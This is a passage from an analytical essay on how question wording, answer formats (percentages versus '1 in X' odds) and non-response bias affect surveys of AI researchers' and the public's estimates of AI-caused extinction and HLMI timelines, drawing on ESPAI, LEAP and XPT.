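where s is the support for each description. Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 9. The judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. If the question spells out several kinds of catastrophe, the support might rise to 1.5 and the probability to about 14%. If it spells out several ways for things to go well instead, the support for "no catastrophe" might rise to 12, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 8%. Tversky and Koehler call this spelling out "unpacking".

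The five-outcome question lists four alternatives to the extremely bad outcome and gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example. This should lower the answers for the extremely bad outcome. Naming disempowerment beside extinction describes the disaster in more detail, which should raise the answers to the extinction questions. The rise is not necessarily a mistake, because someone who had forgotten about disempowerment has good reason to give a higher number after a reminder.

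Unpacking an event into examples does not always raise its judged probability. The psychologist Edward Wisniewski and his co-authors compared judgements of events described in general terms with judgements of the same events unpacked. They found no evidence of the predicted increase, and unrepresentative examples lowered the judged probability. A survey that illustrated AI catastrophe with far-fetched stories might therefore get lower answers than one that gave no examples.

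### Two experiments on timing

ESPAI's largest wording effects are in its forecasts of when machines will match human workers. AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI, the point at which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. But in 2023 the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and of full automation in 2116. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

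Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and full automation forecasts differ by 69 years, but they point out that the two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who forecast full automation had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The assumption about science could explain the gap only if researchers thought a major disruption very likely. The preliminary questions seem a better explanation. Thinking about one of the hardest jobs to automate brings a concrete obstacle to mind and, in the terms of support theory, unpacks the reasons for delay.

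Another method gave a result much closer to the HLMI forecast. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. Grace and colleagues call this method very rough, partly because nobody knows how many areas would have to reach human level before AI as a whole did.

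The other experiment changed only the format. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats measure how the probability of feasibility rises over time, but the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34. In 2022 the figures were 29 and 46 years. The well-known 2047 date combines answers from both formats.

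The format shifted the forecast by 17 years in both rounds, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The shift in opinion was still real, because even the later 2023 figure of 34 years is below the combined 2022 forecast of 37. Rounds can still be compared if the wording stays the same, but the dates themselves cannot be taken at face value.

Grace and colleagues count these effects as evidence against the accuracy of their respondents' forecasts. There is little reason to expect extinction estimates to be more reliable, since researchers can compare forecasts about machine abilities with the progress they see at work but have no such check on forecasts of human extinction. AI Impacts used the two formats only for technical milestones, so nobody knows which year its respondents would have named for a 5% chance of extinction.

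### The correction to the LEAP report

Wording can mislead the people who write up a survey as well as those who answer it. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of a fixed panel, since 2025. In the first LEAP report, the institute stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. But it had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best match.

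The difference can be large, according to titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Take a panellist who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Reporting this as her probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by more than half. Her best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, as it does in LEAP, she should answer 36%. If the penalty is proportional to the error, she should answer 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case.

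Few people would work this out in the middle of a survey. The question took up three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and nothing at the end reminded panellists what they had to estimate. One panellist, the superforecaster David Mathers (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts), admitted that he had misread it. Others may have given their own probability of rapid progress, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objects that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which may have influenced what panellists regarded as normal progress.

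The institute corrected its text, which now presents the 23% as the expected share of panellists. It also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, so a forecast of rapid progress can't be scored unless somebody judges the outcome. The panel's vote provides that judgment. titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable but would also ask experts directly for their own probability. The error affected one of 18 questions, and titotal does not think it undermines the rest of the report.

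ESPAI asks directly for the respondent's own probability, so it avoids this confusion. The price is that nobody can score the answers.

### The defence from stable medians

AI Impacts can reply that its extinction results barely changed with the wording. Of the eight medians it has published for extremely bad or extinction-level outcomes (one from 2016, three from 2022 and four from 2023), six are 5% and two are 10%. AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more, since anyone who sees a 5% chance within 100 years must see at least that much over all time.

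The eight similar medians are strong evidence of what researchers will say, since bad wording could explain one odd median but is unlikely to explain eight similar ones. They are weaker evidence that the figure is precise. A change from 5% to 10% is a doubling, just like a change from 17 years to 34, and looks smaller only because the numbers are small. The 2023 means also vary by a factor of about two, from 9% to 19.4%.

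The eight questions also came from the same organisation, used similar phrases and asked for percentages, not odds. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which gave a median of 2%, changed more of the wording, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts warns against comparing much of that survey's data directly with its own, because wording has such large effects. A range of 2% to 10% is a safer estimate of how a typical researcher would answer a question of this kind than the single figure of 5%.

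## Percentages, odds and frequencies

ESPAI respondents give the probability of an extinction-level outcome as a percentage. A 5% chance, a 1 in 20 chance and odds of 1 to 19 are the same probability, but people don't always treat them the same. The format can affect both the number a respondent gives and how large that number seems to a reader.

These two effects can run in opposite directions. In 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor published experiments in which forensic psychologists and psychiatrists judged how likely patients were to harm someone after leaving a psychiatric hospital. Clinicians who answered with a frequency, such as 10 out of 100, gave lower estimates on average than those who answered with a percentage. But clinicians who read someone else's estimate were more alarmed by frequencies. When told that patients similar to the one they were judging had a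 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% refused to discharge him, compared with 41% when the same estimate was given as 20 out of every 100 such patients. Slovic and his colleagues thought that frequencies call up more frightening images, because people can easily picture 20 violent patients.

If AI researchers behave like these clinicians, a survey that asked for frequencies would get lower estimates than ESPAI does, and the public would find those estimates more frightening than the equivalent percentages.

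### Reading a probability

Frequencies have a clear advantage in one kind of calculation. In 1995, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems. In one, about breast cancer screening, 1% of the women have cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Students had to work out how likely a woman with a positive result was to have cancer. When the problems used percentages, students reasoned correctly on 16% of them.

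Other versions of the problems used what Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as a person might come across them. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 have a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also have a positive mammogram. It is now easy to see that 8 of the 103 women with positive mammograms, or about 8%, have cancer. Students reasoned correctly on 46% of the problems in this form.

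The counts help because they show how large each group is. No such counts exist for extinction by AI, so "1 in 20" is only another way to write 5%. The mammogram result is therefore no reason to expect better estimates from researchers who answer in that form.

Frequencies are not always better for readers, either. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests them for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but warns against comparing risks in the form "1 in X". Some readers take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. They could make the same mistake if the survey medians of 2% and 5% were written as 1 in 50 and 1 in 20. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a weather-forecast experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood probabilities better than frequencies.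 Giving both formats, with the same denominator throughout, is a simple precaution.

### The public survey alongside XPT

Changing the format of the answer had a far larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various global disasters. The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. The graduates answered in percentages, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

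The institute then surveyed the same sample again using a different method. It first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then estimated the risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in a value for X.

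| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The medians may exaggerate how far most individuals moved. Suppose 48 of 100 people first answer 0% or 1% and the other 52 answer 5% or more, so the median is at least 5%. If the 48 now write odds of one in many millions, the median falls to that level when only three others do the same. Comparing each person's two answers would show whether something like this happened, but comparing the two medians can't.

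The lower figures are hard to defend as estimates, which is a reason to doubt that they show what people really believed. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 is less than 1 in a billion per year. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction rate of very roughly 1 in a million per year. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk may well be lower, but nuclear weapons and engineered viruses add to their total risk.

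Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general reason to distrust tiny probabilities. An expert's calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose someone argues that the risk from AI is 1 in 30 million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, or 300 times the original figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Few people who answer an online survey have an argument about extinction that deserves even 99.9% confidence.

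The percentages may be too high, though. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, note that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, yet give them too little weight in choices they make from experience. They found in three laboratory experiments and a field study that the two tendencies can occur together. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a similar problem in forecasting, where people ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks about it and then give it too much weight. Asking about extinction in a survey could have the same effect.

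Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suspects that many people who give a low number don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He gives an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). An interviewer asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15%, which many people who work on extinction risk find alarming.

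### Separating the format from the examples

The public experiment can't show whether the "1 in X" format or the examples lowered the answers, because the institute changed both at once. People also answered the percentage question first, and some may have taken the second question as a hint to reconsider.

Either change could plausibly have a large effect. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader points out that people mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for events like elections, where the chances are usually between 5% and 95%. Another expects the examples to matter more, since several were extremely rare events.

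There is some direct evidence that the examples matter. When Karger's team removed the rarest examples and asked the public again, several people chose the rarest one that remained. Karger suggests that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer is closer to a verbal description than a numerical estimate, and nobody should use it in a cost-benefit calculation.

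Examples can also push an answer up. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. One person's guess is weak evidence, but it illustrates how an example can give people useful information as well as anchor their answers.

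One reader would also like to see percentages with rare examples (such as 0.0003% for death by lightning) and odds with common examples (such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die). A better experiment would test these two versions, the two that the institute has already used, and two more needed to complete the comparison, for a total of six groups.

| | No examples | Common examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|
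| Percentage | First public survey | Not yet tried in XPT | Reader's proposal |
| "1 in X" | Not yet tried in XPT | Reader's proposal | Second public survey |

The organisers would assign each person to one group at random and ask them only once. If the format is responsible, the two rows will differ whichever examples people see. If the examples are responsible, the columns will differ and the rows will look alike. The two may also interact. For example, rare examples may lower the answers only when people don't have to type a string of zeros after a decimal point.

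Such an experiment would show what changes the answers, but not which answers are most accurate. To test accuracy, each group would also have to estimate risks with known rates, such as deaths from falling fridges. If a format improved those estimates, there would be more reason to use it for extinction, but the case would not be conclusive, because death rates can be looked up and extinction has no rate.

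### Scales, round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

The range of an answer scale influences people's estimates even when the format stays the same. In the experiments about violent patients, clinicians gave lower probabilities when the scale left more room for distinctions among small ones. Switching from probabilities to frequencies did not remove the effect, and neither did teaching clinicians how to make such judgements. They were judging cases from their own field, so expertise is evidently not enough to prevent the effect.

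Many probability scales leave almost no room for very small probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) presents one such scale, used by experts who estimated the probabilities for a medical model of the oesophagus. It places verbal expressions beside the numbers, with the word "(almost)" at each end for very small and very large probabilities. The scale is convenient for an expert with many probabilities to estimate, but it puts 1% and 0.0001% at practically the same point.

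*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) uses a slider that stretches the two ends. Its annotators judged how probable one sentence was, given another. The slider's position x, from 0 to 10,000, translates into a probability by the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − 5,000)))

where β sets how strongly the ends stretch. Moving the slider by a fixed distance multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, wherever the slider starts. Suppose such a slider runs from odds of 1 to a million at the left to a million to 1 at the right. The point a quarter of the way along stands for about 0.1%, whereas on an ordinary slider it stands for 25%.

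A researcher who believes the probability is 5% would choose 5% on either slider. One who only feels that extinction is unlikely, and clicks well to the left of the middle, would give very different probabilities on the two. Testing both sliders on random groups of AI researchers would therefore give some idea of how many have a definite number in mind.

Rounding makes the typed answers in ESPAI less precise than they look. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied rounding in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. People who answer such surveys tend to use single percentage points near 0% and 100% and multiples of five elsewhere. Manski and Molinari infer how each person rounds from the pattern of their answers, then replace each answer with a range. For someone who uses only multiples of five, 5% could mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%.

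Respondents who answer only in multiples of five and don't want to call extinction impossible will say at least 5%, however small they believe the chance to be, because 5% is their smallest option above zero. The question in which respondents divide 100% among five outcomes may encourage this, because multiples of five are easy to add up.

Some people say 50% when they mean that they don't know. In 1999, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin examined the unusually large number of 50s that surveys collect when people can write any probability. They concluded that many of these people meant "fifty-fifty" as an expression of uncertainty, not as a one-in-two chance. Showing people a numbered scale from 0% to 100% reduced the excess. ESPAI respondents type in their answers, so the survey's results could well include some 50s of this kind.

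If 10% of the answers to the general extinction question were such 50s, they would contribute 5 points of the 16.2% mean, and removing them would lower the mean to about 12.4%. The median would hardly change. The middle answer would be the one now at the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts reports is also 5% for the extinction questions taken together.

### Would AI researchers shift as the public did?

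One reader of the XPT announcement asks whether the well-known statistic could instead have been that the median AI expert puts the risk at 1 in 50,000. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the answer format probably had a smaller effect on tournament participants than on the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The reader agrees but replies that the drop was six orders of magnitude, so a smaller effect could still be large. A shift of only four orders of magnitude would reduce the experts' estimates ten-thousandfold.

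Question format also affects AI researchers' answers, as their differing forecasts for HLMI show. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports such effects on every prediction question in the first ESPAI, as well as in pilot studies. But those effects were differences of years or decades, far smaller than a factor of 600,000.

Katja Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for doubting that researchers who say 5% mean something far smaller. One is that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and she finds it hard to see why they would enter 5. This is a good reply to the idea that people round up a tiny number they already have in mind, but a weaker one to the possibility that they have only a feeling that extinction is unlikely and choose a percentage that seems to fit. Khan's 15% looks like an answer of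 that sort, and the habit of thinking in fives can also lead people from "very unlikely" to 5%.

Grace also points out that many researchers said 10% or 50%. Even if 5% meant less than 1%, it would be strange if these higher answers were also confused attempts to enter tiny numbers. The 2023 results support her. On the general question, 53% of respondents gave less than 10%. Even if the percentage format had inflated all of these answers and the respondents had really meant zero, correcting them would lower the mean only from 16.2% to a little over 13%.

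The median is more fragile. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and correctly says that this alone doesn't change the median. But on the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. If they all meant something tiny, and another 9% of respondents gave similarly tiny answers in a different format, the median would be tiny too. The 5% headline figure could therefore disappear even if the change of format affected researchers much less than it affects the public.

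She also argues that if seeing examples of rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, she would expect the same to happen outside surveys, and those who had thought longest about AI to give the lowest numbers. But respondents who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher answers. This is evidence against the idea that the answers come from a brief confusion that a little thought would correct. It is not decisive, because people who find AI frightening are more likely to think about it a lot. People who discuss extinction by AI also usually do so in percentages, so even those who have thought about it a lot may have had very little practice with odds of one in a million.

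The median superforecaster in the XPT put the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 at 0.0001%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* counts seven XPT participants, six of them superforecasters, who gave AI a zero chance of causing extinction by 2100. Excluding the zeros, the lowest 5% of forecasts for that whole period were roughly 1 in a million or less. People with practice in forecasting evidently do write tiny probabilities when they believe them. Most AI researchers lack that practice, though they are much more comfortable with numbers than the average college graduate.

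Changing the response format would probably shift researchers' estimates much less than it shifted the public's. Those who gave 10% or more seem unlikely to have meant one in a million. The 5% median deserves less confidence, since it depends on a fairly small group whose answers might change with the format.

### Tests of low-probability forecasting

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, as of September 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" method on experts or superforecasters. Grace wrote in October 2025 that, to her knowledge, the effect had appeared only once. She added that even if it were common among highly numerate people, researchers would still have to find out whether the lower answers were more reliable than the usual ones.

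The institute has been working on that problem. In 2023, Morris announced plans to test whether top forecasters can judge very small probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the organisers know the truth. One method would ask people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as a lightning strike. A commenter, Stan Pinsent, suggests that respondents could instead choose an order of magnitude, for example between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down, which wouldn't require them to know how likely a lightning strike is.

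A year later, Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking people for low and mid-range probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but Karger did not yet know whether the finding would hold up.

Progress is slow partly because rare events happen too seldom to test forecasts of them easily. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events and another gives 0.01%. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events will occur, and the second will then have the better score. Telling 1 in a million from 1 in 30 million in this way would take millions of questions. Questions about known death rates avoid the problem because the experimenter can check an answer at once, but they are very different from questions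 about extinction by AI. Karger hopes to narrow this gap with questions of intermediate difficulty, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Past rates are still a guide to the answer, but new technology could make them unreliable.

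## Who answers and who does not

The 5% median describes the researchers who replied to the survey. In 2023, about one in seven of those AI Impacts could reach did so. If the researchers who did not reply hold different views, the median has non-response bias, and more replies from the sort of people who already respond would not correct it.

### Whom the surveys try to reach

Nobody keeps a list of all AI researchers, so every team that wants to describe them has to survey a stand-in group. The 2023 round of ESPAI, which headlines present as a survey of "AI researchers", used everyone who had published at one of six leading venues the year before. The 2,778 people who replied were 15% of those with a working address and about 13% of everyone on the original list.

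O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sampled from a broader population than ESPAI did. They collected 43,325 articles posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI categories of a large preprint server, identified 165,226 authors and wrote to a random 99,516 of them. Their population includes scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it, so a sociologist who once wrote about chatbots could be in it but would probably not be in ESPAI's.

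### How many people reply

ESPAI's response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues defend these rates as normal for a large survey of specialists. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% but predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. However, other surveys with similar rates may also be biased, so a normal rate doesn't show that ESPAI's results are unbiased.

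Most other recent surveys of AI researchers have had lower response rates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a May 2024 survey of authors from much the same conferences. The invitation mentioned no topic more specific than AI, and 6.2% of recipients took part.

| Survey | Year | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobao Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI | 2022 | 738 | 17% |
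| Julian Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI | 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 2024 | 582 | 6% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 | 4% |

The 4% in the last row is the figure AI Impacts uses to compare the two surveys, and it is a little unfair. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% because they count all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the team analysed the 4,260 who had also ticked "yes" on the consent form. The fairest comparison is probably finished questionnaires as a share of all addresses contacted, which is 13% for ESPAI in 2023 and 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues.

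ESPAI's advantage is still large, and money and persistence probably explain much of it. AI Impacts paid $50, announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing and sent two. They accept that some self-selection is likely, since people who enjoy answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Higher payments may not help much more, since the ESPAI organisers tried $100 in 2022 and, if anything, fewer people replied.

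The survey with the highest response rate in the table had the lowest median for an extremely bad outcome, 2%, possibly because a higher rate brings in less worried people. But the first ESPAI, in 2016, had a median of 5% even though its response rate was somewhat higher than the 2023 round's.

### What a low response rate allows

A low response rate makes a large bias possible, but doesn't create one. For an average, the error is

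error = share who did not reply × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

In 2023, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%, and 85% of the people surveyed did not reply. If those who did not reply would also have averaged 9%, their absence caused no error, and this would be true even if only 1% had replied. If they would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone is 5.6%, and the survey overstates it by 3.4 percentage points.

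The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the people who did not reply. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Because only 15% of the people the survey reached replied, these respondents make up 0.15 × 58% = 8.7% of everyone it reached. The replies alone can place the share in the whole population only between 8.7%, if no non-respondent would have said 5% or more, and 8.7% + 85% = 93.7%, if all of them would have.

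The median is at least 5% as long as half the population would give 5% or more. With p as the share of non-respondents who would do so, the turning point is

0.087 + 0.85p = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 0.49. The median for the whole population is therefore below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would give 5% or more. Among respondents the figure was 58%, so a gap of nine or ten points between the two groups is enough.

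It is easier to judge whether such a gap is plausible by looking at response rates. Call researchers who would give at least 5% "worried", and suppose that they are k times as likely to reply as the others. The true share of worried researchers is then

58 / (58 + 42k)

The table applies this to the 2023 survey. The last column assumes that researchers who would put the chance of extinction at 10% or more reply at the same rate as other worried researchers.

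| k | Response rate of the worried | Response rate of the others | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| 1.37 | 17% | 13% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 21% | 11% | 41% | 27% |
| 3 | 28% | 9% | 31% | 21% |
| 10 | 72% | 7% | 12% | 8% |

The 5% median is sensitive to small differences in response rates. If 17% of worried researchers replied and 13% of the others did, a difference nobody running the survey would notice, the true median would be below 5%, probably at one of the popular answers just under it, such as 2% or 3%.

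The claim that many researchers see a real risk is much more robust. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply, about a fifth of all researchers would still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. For that share to be as low as 8%, nearly three quarters of all worried researchers would have had to answer an email that did not mention the risk.

### Evidence that the bias is small

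The vague invitation is the best protection against bias, since people can't easily refuse a survey because of a topic they don't know about. They could still open it, look at the questions and leave. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 left without answering anything. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, including them would lower the share of respondents who gave at least 5% from 58% to 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. That assumption is extreme, since AI Impacts points out that these people could see only the first three pages and that extinction came up only on the third, so many had probably left before they reached it.

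About 95% of respondents to the 2023 survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts argues that if many researchers had declined the survey because they disliked questions about extinction, many others should have quit when they reached one. This inference is reasonable, although the promise of $50 may have kept some annoyed respondents going.

The same defence doesn't work for 2022, when only 73% finished. Of the 738 participants, 559 answered the question about long-run outcomes, and 48% of those gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. If everyone who dropped out before that question would have given less than 10%, the share among all 738 would have been 36%, close to the 38% found in 2023. The lower dropout rate in 2023 could therefore explain some, or in the extreme case all, of the apparent fall in concern between the two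 rounds.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

None of these differences is likely to have inflated the median much. Researchers in industry and universities gave the same median. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the population. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than others, so having too few of them would make the result too low.

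The effect of seniority is less clear. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, almost the same as among all respondents. But among those who had spent 20 years or more in their field, the figure was 48%, which puts their median below 5%. This difference could be due to chance, because in a related comparison the team had data on years in the field for only about 200 people. If it is real, and if experienced researchers are too busy to reply, the survey somewhat overstates the field's concern.

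These checks show whether respondents resemble non-respondents in gender, region or citations, but not in opinion. They also show that response rates can easily differ between groups. Academics were more than one and a half times as likely to reply as people in industry, a larger difference than the ratio of 1.37 that would shift the median. When the invitation hides the topic, opinions about extinction should affect who replies less than a person's job does, but a modest effect would be enough to shift the median.

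People who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part, and AI Impacts says that a handful wrote to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 58% to 53% and leave the median at 5%.

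AI Impacts makes the same point with a different group. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, while those who had thought about it a lot gave 9%, so the 5% did not come from enthusiasts. This does not show that the survey reached enough sceptics, because people who have barely considered the question and reply for $50 are a poor substitute for people who have considered it, think it is nonsense and do not respond.

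### The people who refuse

Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he read through the 2023 survey's questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built.

Müller and Bostrom had met the same reaction a decade earlier. They worried that people who think HLMI is unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore their survey, and one invited conference speaker wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email to answer. The three who did all expected HLMI earlier than the average respondent in their group, so Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry. But three answers are very few, the comparison covered dates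 rather than danger, and the most hostile people presumably still did not answer.

Refusals like Dietterich's may make the remaining sample more worried. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 24% of researchers disagreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) is inevitable. Only 1% of them named extinction or loss of control as their greatest worry, compared with 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable. If people who doubt that AGI is inevitable are more likely to refuse a survey that asks them to imagine HLMI, the survey loses some of the least worried people in the field.

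How many refusals of this kind would it take? Suppose that a fraction f of non-respondents stayed away because of their views, that none of them would have given 5% or more, and that all the others would have answered as respondents did. The share of worried researchers in the whole population is then

58% × (1 − 0.85f)

The 5% median no longer holds if opinion accounts for more than about 16% of non-response. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they declined to take part. Twelve people did, and two of them (17%) said they feared the consequences of such research, such as support for slowing AI down or less attention to other problems. AI Impacts suggests that opinion might account for something like 10% of non-response, though it thinks even that is unlikely. With only twelve answers from tens of thousands of people, 10% and 17% are equally believable, but the 5% median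 holds only at 10%.

The results presumably include at least one critic. Tim van Erven, who calls the questions "baseless speculation", took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, but only because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her to ask for more work. That habit would bias the results only if busy people hold different views from other researchers. Mitchell suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers and people who are keen to be heard.

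Some researchers may also refuse because they know who runs the survey. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement whose main concerns include extinction by AI. Scientific American reports that this has made some researchers suspicious of the survey's framing. Grace replied that it is hard to prevent criticism of her team for being effective altruists, but that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction.

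The organisers have a little evidence on whether recognising who is behind the survey affects who responds. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Every combination had a response rate of 8% to 9% before further reminders. In the 2024 round, four respondents mentioned Grace by name in their comments. AI Impacts concludes that recognition has little influence, though it admits the logo test was not a careful experiment. Equal response rates would not rule out an effect, because a familiar logo could attract one worried researcher for each sceptic it puts off, making the sample more worried without changing the rate.

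A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that many AI researchers don't seem concerned and so may never have opened the survey. The organisers replied by asking where that impression came from and why it should be less biased than the survey. This is a fair question, because most people form their view of the field's opinion from colleagues and social media, which are smaller and much more selective samples than the survey's.

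### What strong selection looks like

Two surveys from early 2026 show what happens when an interest in extinction determines who is in the room.

In February, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees beforehand, most of them leaders in AI safety and related fields. Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as ESPAI's median. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas.

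The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had come to a talk in March about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their median answer to the adapted ESPAI question was in the 40–60% band.

| Group | How people came to be in it | Median |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents, 2023 | Published at a leading venue and answered a vague invitation | 5% |
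| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Attended a summit on existential risk | 25% |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | Came to a talk about extinction by AI | 40–60% |

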